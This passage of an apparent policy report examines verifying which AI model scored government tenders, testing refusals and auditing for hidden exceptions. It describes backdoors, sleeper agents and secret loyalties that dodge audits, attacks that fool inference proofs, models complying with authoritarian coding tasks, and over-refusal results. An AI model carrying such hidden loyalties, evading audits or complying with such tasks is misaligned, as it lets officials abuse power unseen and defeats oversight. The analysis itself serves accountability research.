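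Exact proofs work with whole numbers. Sable therefore replaces the model with an integer version that specifies every rounding, and the operator has to use this version for its real work. The proof system's arithmetic also starts again from zero after about 2.1 billion. A wrong calculation might therefore appear correct, so Sable has to limit the size of the intermediate values.

Solberg measured the loss of accuracy in an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters. The integer version chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Its score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on a test of school mathematics.

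These losses look tolerable for scoring bids, but they matter for refusals. The ministry would run the integer version, which might accept an official's request that the ordinary version only narrowly declines. The outside body should therefore test and hash the integer version.

### How long an exact proof takes

On one graphics card, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove Qwen2.5-32B's computation on 4,096 tokens and about 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. At public rental prices, these proofs cost 6.4 cents and 28 cents respectively. The proof for 4,096 tokens is a file of about 135 MiB, which one ordinary processor core can check in 19 seconds.

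A ministry could bear a factor of 50 more easily than a company that serves millions of customers, because it has far fewer decisions to prove. Suppose it runs 200 tenders a year with ten bids each, and each bid takes up 16,384 tokens, or very roughly 12,000 words. Proving all 2,000 assessments would take one card about nine days and cost around $560. Proving the ten assessments for the magnate's contract would cost less than $3.

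The length of the documents is a bigger problem. Solberg's card ran out of memory on a text of about 32,000 tokens, and a bid for a road may be hundreds of pages long. The ministry would have to split the bid up or use larger machines. If it split the bid, officials would choose which parts the AI sees together, and they could abuse that new power.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights, and an outsider could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 of them. This does not matter if the weights are already public. Publishing the weights also lets anyone compute the code from the file. The ministry could still fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, but the altered model would no longer match the code.

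Anthropic's FlashProve, a research prototype from November 2026, can also handle a model with secret weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. On one H100, a widely used AI chip, the system handled about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and the operator has to repeat this step only after about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was under 19 MB, and checking it on a single processor thread took 21 seconds.

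The proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, and 94 times under the heaviest load. But proof systems are improving quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but has not published its code. Its system accepts texts of up to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

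FlashProve's limits matter more for a refusal than for a customer checking which model she is paying for. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, so it could not cover a full bid. Its default proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. That would be of some use if the ministry required the AI to begin each reply with either "refuse" or "proceed". An optional check covers every token of a stored reply, but it accepts some words that were not the model's first choice, so an official might be able to change a 71 to a 72, though probably not to a 91.

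FlashProve has the same trouble with floating-point arithmetic as Sable. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test, none of 192 replies from conventional floating-point processing matched the integer version's top choice at every token.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the protocol secure. The Lean proof does not cover the program that generates the protocol's proofs, and the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all agree. The time taken to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights. A government that wanted to rely on the system would need someone independent to review the code.

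### Checking only part of the work

Song's FlashProve-Next, which is separate from Anthropic's project, runs the model in its normal floating-point form instead of converting it to integers, and records intermediate results. A second program then commits to the record and proves a random sample of it. For each sampled piece, it shows that the result differs from the correct one by no more than rounding could explain. The commitment covers the weights and hidden system prompts, and the proof reveals neither.

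The tolerance has to fit the software. When Song tried a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, 2,268 of 3,024 results in one test fell outside the permitted range, by a factor of up to 31, even though nobody had cheated. An operator would have to settle such details before the first tender, because a ministry that can blame missing evidence on a technical fault has another way to avoid the check.

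A sample can miss things. At Song's default settings, an operator may skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass every time. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k random samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the work is bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The scheme takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in total. To give the same assurance against an operator who tampers with only a tenth of the work, it would need 2,073 samples in total, and the proof would require about 6.6 times the resources.

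These settings make sense against a company that wants to save money, since using a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation wrong. The minister isn't trying to save money, so she could let the strict model do everything properly and then change one word in its answer. If the answer has 500 tokens and the scheme samples 105 of them, it would find the change only about 19% of the time. In the version without a live checker, she could also discard a failed proof and try again with fresh random numbers. Song states that the system does not protect against small changes of this kind.

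FlashProve-Next also works on a much smaller scale so far. Song reports that proving took about 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B.

Other schemes are much faster because their guarantees are weaker. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) treats the values inside the model as points on a polynomial with several variables and commits to that polynomial. The checker then asks the operator to reveal values from the layers that matter most to the answer. For Llama 2, an older Meta model, this added 0.97% to the operator's running time, and checking took 0.12% as long as running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) checks random parts of a recorded computation. This cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds on models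 including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

TensorCommitments seems a poor fit for the minister, despite its low overhead. It needs a trusted party to generate its parameters and protect the secret used to create them. Anyone who knew that secret could forge evidence, so the ministry could not be that party. The checker also receives the model, so the weights do not stay secret. Above all, the cryptography guarantees only that the operator reveals the same values it committed to. Baser and colleagues write that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance". Whether a false answer gets caught depends on which values the checker asks for.

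### An auditor who runs the model again

An auditor with a copy of the weights could repeat the computation instead of relying on a proof. Because of rounding differences, she can't just compare the two answers word for word. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that accounts for these differences. They wanted to catch an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its replies, but the method can also detect other tampering.

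The operator records the seed, the starting number for the model's random choices. The auditor runs the finished answer through her own copy of the model and computes how likely an honest run with that seed would be to pick each token. Checking an answer this way is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues report that, with no more than 300 tokens of output, this kind of check almost perfectly detected a provider who had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

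An audit still leaves some room to change the answer. If the model was almost undecided between 70 and 71 points, the auditor would have to accept either. But the auditor would probably notice an answer of 91, or an approval where the model would have refused.

Operators can also save fingerprints, compact summaries of the model's internal numerical values, for the auditor to compare with her own. She can use them to detect the same compression from as few as two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that someone ran the model over the text, not that the model wrote it. An official could type the award himself, run the strict model over it and save genuine fingerprints.

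The audit office, or a university abroad, would have to keep the weights secret and run its own machines. The magnate would also have to trust the institution's staff, who might be influenced in a way that a mathematical proof can't be. But this method uses the ordinary version of the model and needs no elaborate cryptography, so it is probably the one a government could start using soonest.

| Method | What an outsider has to trust | Cost | Do secret weights stay secret? |
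|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-chip attestation | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access | Small | Yes, unless someone breaks the chip |
| FlashProve | The cryptography and the checking program | 72–94 times ordinary processing | Yes, apart from possible leaks through timing |
| Sable | The cryptography and the checking program | 41–50 times ordinary processing | No, so it suits public weights |
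| FlashProve-Next | The same, and that tampering is not too small to catch | About 450 GPU seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| TensorCommitments | Whoever set up the system, and the choice of layers to check | 0.97% for the operator, 0.12% for the checker | No |
| Running the model again | The auditor and her machines | A second, faster pass over each text | Only if the auditor protects them |

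The road contract justifies paying for a method that covers every word of the answer, because a single changed digit can decide who wins.

### Which model did the ministry commit to?

A valid proof ties an answer to the weights behind the published code, whatever those weights are. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, show that when the weights are secret, a provider can announce a large model, commit to weights that fit the announced design and supply valid proofs, while doing only as much computation as a much smaller model needs. This does not break the cryptography, which never compares the committed weights with any other model or measures the computation behind an answer. Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights, which anyone can inspect.

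The minister has no reason to exaggerate the size of her AI, but she could exploit the same gap. If she committed to a version fine-tuned to do what her officials ask, every improper score would still come with a valid proof. The outside body therefore has to compute the code itself, using the file it tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop on verifying AI, current methods seem able to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could then tell whether it is the version that outsiders evaluated or a modified one to which their results no longer apply.

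Even a perfect match shows only which model ran, not whether that model has hidden exceptions. Suppose the tested weights contain an exception that raises the score of any bid containing a certain phrase, and the testers missed it. The magnate's firm includes the phrase in its bid, and the AI gives the bid 91 points. The proof is still valid, because the approved model did produce that score.

In the earlier model of the ally's beliefs, he starts with even odds that a secret override exists, and he stops asking only if the check would find at least 75% of overrides. Suppose he thinks an override is equally likely to be an exception inside the approved model or a swap for another model. Perfect proofs of which model answered would catch every swap but no exceptions, so they would find half of all overrides. After a clean result, he would still see a one in three chance that the minister could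 help him, and he would ask.

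## Tests of models: do they refuse, and can hidden exceptions be found?

Even with valid proof that the approved model scored the bids, the magnate would still have two reasons to ask for his contract. The model might help with an improper request if it is reworded, or it might contain a hidden exception that its testers missed. Researchers have looked for both weaknesses and published their results, which the magnate can read before he decides whether to ask.

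### What developers have promised

An outsider testing an AI's refusals needs a standard to test against. Anthropic published one for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. In the passage closest to the minister's case, quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic tells Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks.

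OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no message to the model can override them, not even one from OpenAI. They are mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could break the law. Rules that only OpenAI can change come next, followed by instructions from developers (customers who build on the model) and then requests from users. A ministry that writes the AI's system prompt counts as a developer, so if a root rule covers bid rigging, the ministry should not be able to lift it through the prompt.

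The minister could show her backer either document, but not a contractor's private promise. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, and either company can rewrite its own document. OpenAI also promises that users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, can learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It only encourages business customers to offer the same, so the ministry could keep its instructions secret.

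The two companies leave different amounts to the model's judgement. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be ruling on morality very broadly. An outsider can more easily test whether a model follows a fixed rule than whether it correctly applies a word like "illegitimate". But a model that only follows rules will probably miss a favour that doesn't obviously break any of them, and a single road contract hardly concentrates power anyway.

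### The Dictatorship Eval

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether models live up to such promises. Hall wrote 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. In some scenarios, the abuser is a company misusing its own AI rather than a government.

The scenarios have six levels of difficulty. At the lowest, Hall asked directly for the harmful thing. Other levels used milder language, several messages, or documents. At the highest, Hall asked for an ordinary change to software whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the rest of the code.

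In March 2026, Hall gave the scenarios to five models without a system prompt. Other AI models graded each model's answers out of five, and a score of at least four counted as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Claude and GPT-5.4 also resisted when Hall spread a request over several messages, but DeepSeek complied every time.

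But when coding tasks served the same kinds of aims, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude, however, declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents, which Hall describes as a very rare refusal.

This weakens the minister's excuse, because a tender system is also software, and the ministry may well use AI to maintain the program that adds up the points. The magnate could read Hall's results and conclude that an AI that won't raise his score might still help a programmer change how scores are calculated.

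Hall complains that the models could not tell what they were helping to build, even when the code made it obvious. Hall doesn't conclude that models should refuse more requests of every kind. The same request can be ordinary administration in one office and repression in another, and an AI that declined whatever might be misused would be useless to an honest ministry.

The results are early and rather rough. Hall had not yet compared the AI graders with human ones, and the published examples concern surveillance, courts and propaganda, not contracts. Hall also tested the models as an ordinary user, so the results don't cover what an official with special access could do.

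### Tests of newer models

Two months later, Anthropic began using Hall's scenarios to train and evaluate Claude. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved on them. Some improvement is expected after training on the test, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle scenarios it has never seen. Hall wants more scenarios, kept secret from the developers, and wants other companies to use them too. Hall also thinks a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

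Most of the evidence on newer models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. It also mentions a "helpful only" version without safeguards during training, so a more compliant Claude does exist, though customers don't normally get it.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had fewer failures than Opus 4.8 in tests about election integrity. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better when the system prompt included safety instructions. But the ministry decides whether to include such instructions in its own prompt.

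*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later release, reports that Mythos 5.1 too readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This relative weakness matters more here. An outsider would have to pretend to be an official, but the minister's staff are officials and would only have to exaggerate what they are allowed to do.

Models also still differ a great deal in how often they refuse. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports a later run of Hall's test on 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. The magnate therefore has little reason to believe "the AI refuses" without knowing which AI the ministry bought.

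In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, 12 American and 12 Chinese, on requests closer to the magnate's. They wrote 576 requests in which someone wants to gain power, take it away from someone else, or do both. Power includes wealth, rank and legal standing, so a business that wants something a competitor has is also covered. None of the requests mentions a method, legal or otherwise.

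| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |

Low refusal rates are not necessarily a fault, because wanting a competitor's customers is often fine. But the pattern does not help the minister. A rigged tender takes a contract from one or two other firms, so it falls nearer the individual end of the scale, where the models refused least. The models refused power-shifting requests set in government more often than average, but they showed a similar trend on control requests that shifted no power.

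Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these tests. In a preliminary check, eight models refused less often on average with reasoning switched on.

### The same favour, asked another way

An AI that refuses most improper requests makes for a much weaker tied-hands excuse than one that refuses all of them, because the magnate can tell the minister to have someone ask again in different words.

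Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the AI refuses 90% of improper requests and that the minister's staff try ten versions of the same one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the earlier model, the ally presses when this chance reaches 20%. To keep it below that level, the AI would have to refuse about 97.8% of such requests.

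Real attempts are not independent, because a model that recognises bid rigging may refuse all ten versions, and one that doesn't may accept the first. Still, the published tests give the magnate good reason to think wording matters. Martorell and colleagues found that each model refused much more often in some languages than in others, and that models refused more when the person asking claimed to be an AI agent, though neither the language nor that claim should affect whether a request is proper.

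Inconsistency also gives the backer another reason to distrust a demonstration, since the minister may have chosen a wording that she knew would fail.

The leader can't solve the problem by buying the AI that refuses most. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell a good reason from a bad one. An AI that also blocks honest corrections would strengthen the minister's case for an override.

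### Backdoors that no feasible inspection can find

A hidden exception in the AI would let the minister's friends succeed where others using the same words fail. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. A procurement AI could likewise change its behavior when a bid contains a particular detail.

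In principle, someone can hide such an exception so well that no auditor will find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it uses to tell applicants, for a fee, how to change a few insignificant digits in their forms so that the model always approves their loans.

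Suppose honest training produces a classifier h, while a dishonest trainer produces another classifier, h̃, together with a key. The key lets her change any input x slightly to get an input x′ that h̃ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly compute a way to tell h̃ from h.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave two main constructions. One uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The altered classifier changes its answer when the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. Any classifier can be altered this way. If the signatures are secure, an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the results has no feasible way to find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. Even if she saw several doctored loan forms, she could not make a new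 one. But an auditor who could read the model itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

The other construction hides the exception even from an auditor who has the weights and all the training data. The trainer uses the right data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two simple kinds of model. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, such as finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

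The second result does not cover the large language models that a ministry would use. The theorem means that no auditor can promise to catch every exception planted by a sufficiently skilled trainer, though it does not make it likely that anyone has planted one. The minister's IT contractor probably lacks that skill, but the company that trained the model may have it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The client could require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with random numbers the trainer did not choose. This takes a lot of computation, and it suits a client who needs only the trainer's computers better than one who needs the trainer's expertise. A little further training may not help, because a trainer can make the signature backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the client knows roughly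 how large the secret changes are. Similarly, a ministry could have every bid retyped into a standard form, but the prices would have to stay exact, and their last digits could hide a key.

Whether a hidden exception can be found depends partly on how it was planted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add training examples with misleading labels. The model has to learn the secret trigger from those examples, so a defender with the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the trigger too. Making the trigger too hard for the defender to learn would also prevent the model from learning it. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together.

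This helps against a contractor who only supplies training examples, but not against a developer who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the exception, and an auditor who has never seen a doctored bid has none. Kaneko's result would be most useful after a scandal, when investigators have the winning bids and want to know what they had in common.

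### What auditors have found

Most exceptions will be less well hidden than the theorem allows. Researchers measure how often auditors find such exceptions by planting a secret behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI auditor could find behaviours hidden in 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into four models, using a different method for each. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

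With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internal activity generally helped less.

The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the secret into the model. When the model had learned it from documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits. When the model had learned it from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

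One model was trained to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally, much like doing a favour for a friend. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed that up. A procurement AI trained to favour the magnate might likewise mention his firm unprompted.

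Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to have a narrow, secret loyalty to one politician. In about 70% of test conversations where a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It almost never did this for another politician, and otherwise it behaved normally.

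Auditors who could only question the models, using five fixed techniques, did not find the hidden loyalty to a politician until they knew the politician's name. Knowing what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty did not help. With the name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers.

That 17% is less discouraging than it looks, because it is a share of answers, not of models. The loyalty showed up in 5 of 30 answers, which would have been enough for an auditor to catch the model. But the loyalty was harder to expose when Lamerton and Roger had mixed the incriminating examples with a lot of harmless training data. In those models, each technique exposed it in at most one of 30 answers, and in one model, none of the techniques exposed it.

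An auditor of the minister's AI could start with the people who fund the minister's campaigns, since there are probably few of them. The auditor could submit the same bid under the magnate's name and under a competitor's, and compare the scores. This should reveal an exception tied to his name, but not one tied to a secret phrase that only his firm knows to include in its bid.

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked an AI to rate how suspicious 100 random conversations from the data were. When an eighth of the data was incriminating, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were real evidence. When about 3% was incriminating, one of the three with the highest rating was. One real find is enough to start an investigation, though a careful attacker might use training data that looks innocent.

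### From detection rates to the magnate's decision

Treated as detection rates, these results mostly fall short of the 75% that would stop the ally in the earlier model from asking:

| Audit | Success rate | Ally's belief in an override after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger, politician unknown | 0% | 0.50 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models, all tools | 22% | 0.44 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 36% | 0.39 |
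| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% | 0.30 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool on the easiest models | 87% | 0.12 |

He stops asking at 0.20, so only the last row would deter him. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which human auditors came close to that row, with three of four teams finding a planted objective. But the experiment used a single model, and four teams are too few to tell a 75% success rate from 50%.

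Auditors in a real ministry may succeed less often than these rates suggest. An auditor who makes ten guesses will be wrong at least nine times, and she would need to confirm the right one before accusing the minister. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces inside a model. If a leader picks whatever auditors tend to miss, the 22% is more relevant than the 58%.

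Repeating the audit may not help much either. Using chat alone, the auditor found one behaviour, a strong concern for animals, in 60 of 64 attempts, but it hardly ever found some others.

On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had a limited budget and was not told what to look for. A real auditor could use a far more capable AI for weeks, concentrate on exceptions that affect bids, and examine past tenders for odd results. She might also have the training data. A well-funded audit today would probably do better than 58% against a clumsily hidden exception, but nobody has measured how well it would do against one hidden skillfully.

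An audit looks more useful when combined with the proofs described in the last section. The proofs detect every swapped model, so if swaps and hidden exceptions are again equally likely, the audit has to find only half of the hidden exceptions for the two checks together to find 75% of overrides. If the audit finds 58% of hidden exceptions, the two checks together find 79% of overrides, the ally's belief that an override exists falls to 0.17, and he doesn't ask.

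But a leader who knows about the proofs will not try a swap. If the ally thinks that four in five overrides are hidden exceptions, the same two checks find only 66% of overrides, and his belief stays at 0.25. The favour worth ten times as much required a detection rate of 98%, and no published audit comes close to that.

### Who would look for a loyalty to the minister?

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that in the United States, an auditor who could find a hidden exception might not want to. It borrows a distinction from a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy between three kinds of hidden objective: a general ideological bias, a backdoor with a specific trigger, and a secret loyalty, which leads the model to help someone whenever it can.

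US agencies have good reason to check models for loyalty to a foreign government or to the developer, but much less reason to check for loyalty to the president or another senior official. Yet every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models for the government belongs to the executive branch. The executive also buys from the developers, controls the export of the chips they need and enforces competition law against them. A company that depends on the government may guess what officials would like without being asked for anything improper.

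The foundation wants Congress to assign the testing of both government and commercial models to an evaluator outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. The evaluator would publish what it could. The foundation also stresses the evaluator's access to the models. In the experiment it cites, which appears to be the 2025 one with four teams, the auditors who succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only question the model failed. Lamerton and Roger's results also suggest that an evaluator should ask for the training data.

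The foundation offers developers an excuse much like "my hands are tied". A company that regularly submits to outside audits could tell an official who wants a secret loyalty that inserting one is "not possible without detection". Given the rates above, this is an exaggeration, but it doesn't need to be strictly true to be believable. If an audit has a 58% chance of exposing the exception, a company with thousands of other customers would be reckless to plant one for a road contract, and the official can see that.

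The prospect of an audit could also help the minister. Even if a clean result alone would not convince her backer, he may believe that the developer would have refused to plant a hidden exception for fear of being caught. If that lowers the probability he assigns to an exception from 0.5 to 0.3, a clean result from an audit with a 58% detection rate lowers it to 0.15, and he stops asking. This works only if the developer expects the auditor to expose an exception. If the audit office reports to the minister, a developer who plants one at her request has little to fear, and her backer can work that out too.

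## Engineering designs: controlling changes, recording overrides and closing other routes

Suppose auditors could find every hidden exception, and a perfect proof showed that the approved model had scored the road bids and refused to favour the magnate's firm. The minister could still help him in four ways. She could:

- order an update, so that a more obliging version scores the next tender
- use a second AI for his contract
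- give the work to a loyal official
- have her staff try the request where nobody records it, and keep only the answer that suits her

Engineers can do a lot about updates and something about second AIs and unrecorded requests, but very little about loyal officials.

### Several keys for one update

If the ministry has published a commitment to its model and system prompt, an update can't help a magnate win a tender that is already open. But the minister could still change the version used for later tenders, which may be enough for a magnate who bids every year.

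Phones already refuse new software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. A device can also require signatures from several organisations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a procedure in which the device hashes the proposed software, checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates, and accepts the update only if at least k of the n signers have approved it.

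Suppose five bodies each hold a key to the procurement AI and any three can approve an update. The minister appoints the heads of two of them, who do as she asks, so she needs only one more. If each of the other three has a 10% chance of giving in to her (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The ally in the earlier model presses whenever the chance is above 20%, so he would still press under this arrangement.

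| Keyholders the minister appoints | Chance of an improper update if three of five must sign | If four of five must sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 27% | 3% |
| 3 | 100% | 19% |

Requiring four signatures protects better than requiring three, but it lets any two keyholders block an update. The minister's two appointees could stop a repair that closes a loophole her friends use. If three signatures are enough, blocking an update takes three keyholders.

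The minister may also gain keys over time. If one of the independent heads retires next spring and she picks the successor, she controls three keys without persuading anybody. It would be safer if different bodies chose the heads, for example parliament, the courts, the opposition and the foreign lender, but even then the heads may not stay independent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a state with several votes would make its representatives vote as a bloc, and a prime minister could similarly press several agencies to vote together.

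The list of keyholders needs protection too, because an update can change who approves later updates. Three compliant keyholders could sign an update that removes the other two. The ministry could prevent this by requiring all five signatures to change the list but only three to fix a bug.

### Rules built into the chip

These proposals come from research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG would pair an AI chip with a small processor that checks whether the chip is being used according to agreed rules. Both would sit inside an enclosure designed to resist or reveal tampering. The designers mainly had agreements between rival states in mind. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several more years to develop.

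*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "binding commitments", rules that a chip's owner accepts voluntarily but cannot remove for some period. Outsiders can verify these rules. The minister could bind the ministry's machines until after the next election and truthfully tell her backer that she can't release them. She could also make some rules permanent, but then nobody could fix a flaw in them.

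Old versions can also stay in use after a stricter one is approved. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each version expires after a few months, and the chip locks unless the approvers sign a new version or extend the old one. If an extension needs only one or two signatures, someone could publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly keep the old one running in some data centres. Suppose auditors discover that the procurement AI will raise a score if an official claims to be correcting a typing error, and the keyholders approve a repair. The minister might want to keep one unrepaired machine so that she can still raise her friends' scores.

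Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension and having chips report which version they run. They also suggest storing each key in a device that numbers whatever it signs, so that the device can't approve two conflicting versions, but this still needs research.

With keys alone, outsiders also can't easily check for secret approvals. A signature proves that a keyholder approved an update, but proving that they didn't approve one would probably require evidence from every device that contains their key. Three keyholders could therefore approve a special version without the other two knowing.

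### Public logs

The web had a similar problem with certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a company called a certificate authority to vouch that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no list of issued certificates on which it could have spotted the false one.

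Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed in response to such attacks, provides that list. Authorities submit certificates to public logs that can only grow. Each log is a Merkle tree, like the one the ministry could use for its model's weights, and the operator regularly signs the single code at the top. Using that code and a few others from the tree, anyone can check that a certificate is in the log, and that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added only at the end. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, a large authority, had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

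A log can reveal changes to its entries, but not entries that were never made. A certificate authority could issue a certificate and not submit it to the log. Certificate Transparency works because the major browsers reject certificates that come without a log's signed receipt, so an unrecorded certificate is of little use to a spy. Independent monitors also have to compare what they see, since an operator might show different versions of the log to different people.

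Apple applied the idea to AI with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the hash of each version of the server software in a public log. The phone sends data to a server only if attestation shows that the server's software is in the log. Apple could still write a harmful version, but it would have to add that version to the log before customers' phones would use it, and researchers can inspect the published software. Customers still have to trust Apple's software on the phone to make the check.

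A ministry could log every new model, system prompt and list of keyholders. It would also need something outside the minister's control to reject whatever is missing from the log, as the browser does. For example, the treasury or the foreign lender could refuse to pay for a road unless the award came with a proof from a logged version. Without such a check, the magnate could find nothing wrong with the log and still suspect that the version used for his friends was never in it.

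### Grok's published instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried publishing its system prompts without such a check. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok, according to the company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI called the change unauthorised, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February as well, after Grok briefly censored some sources. It now promised to publish its prompts so that the public could review every change.

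Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed several lines in its instructions, including a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are "politically correct". The software developer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison advised it to automate the process. The omission may have been an oversight, but it misinformed anyone who relied on the public record that week.

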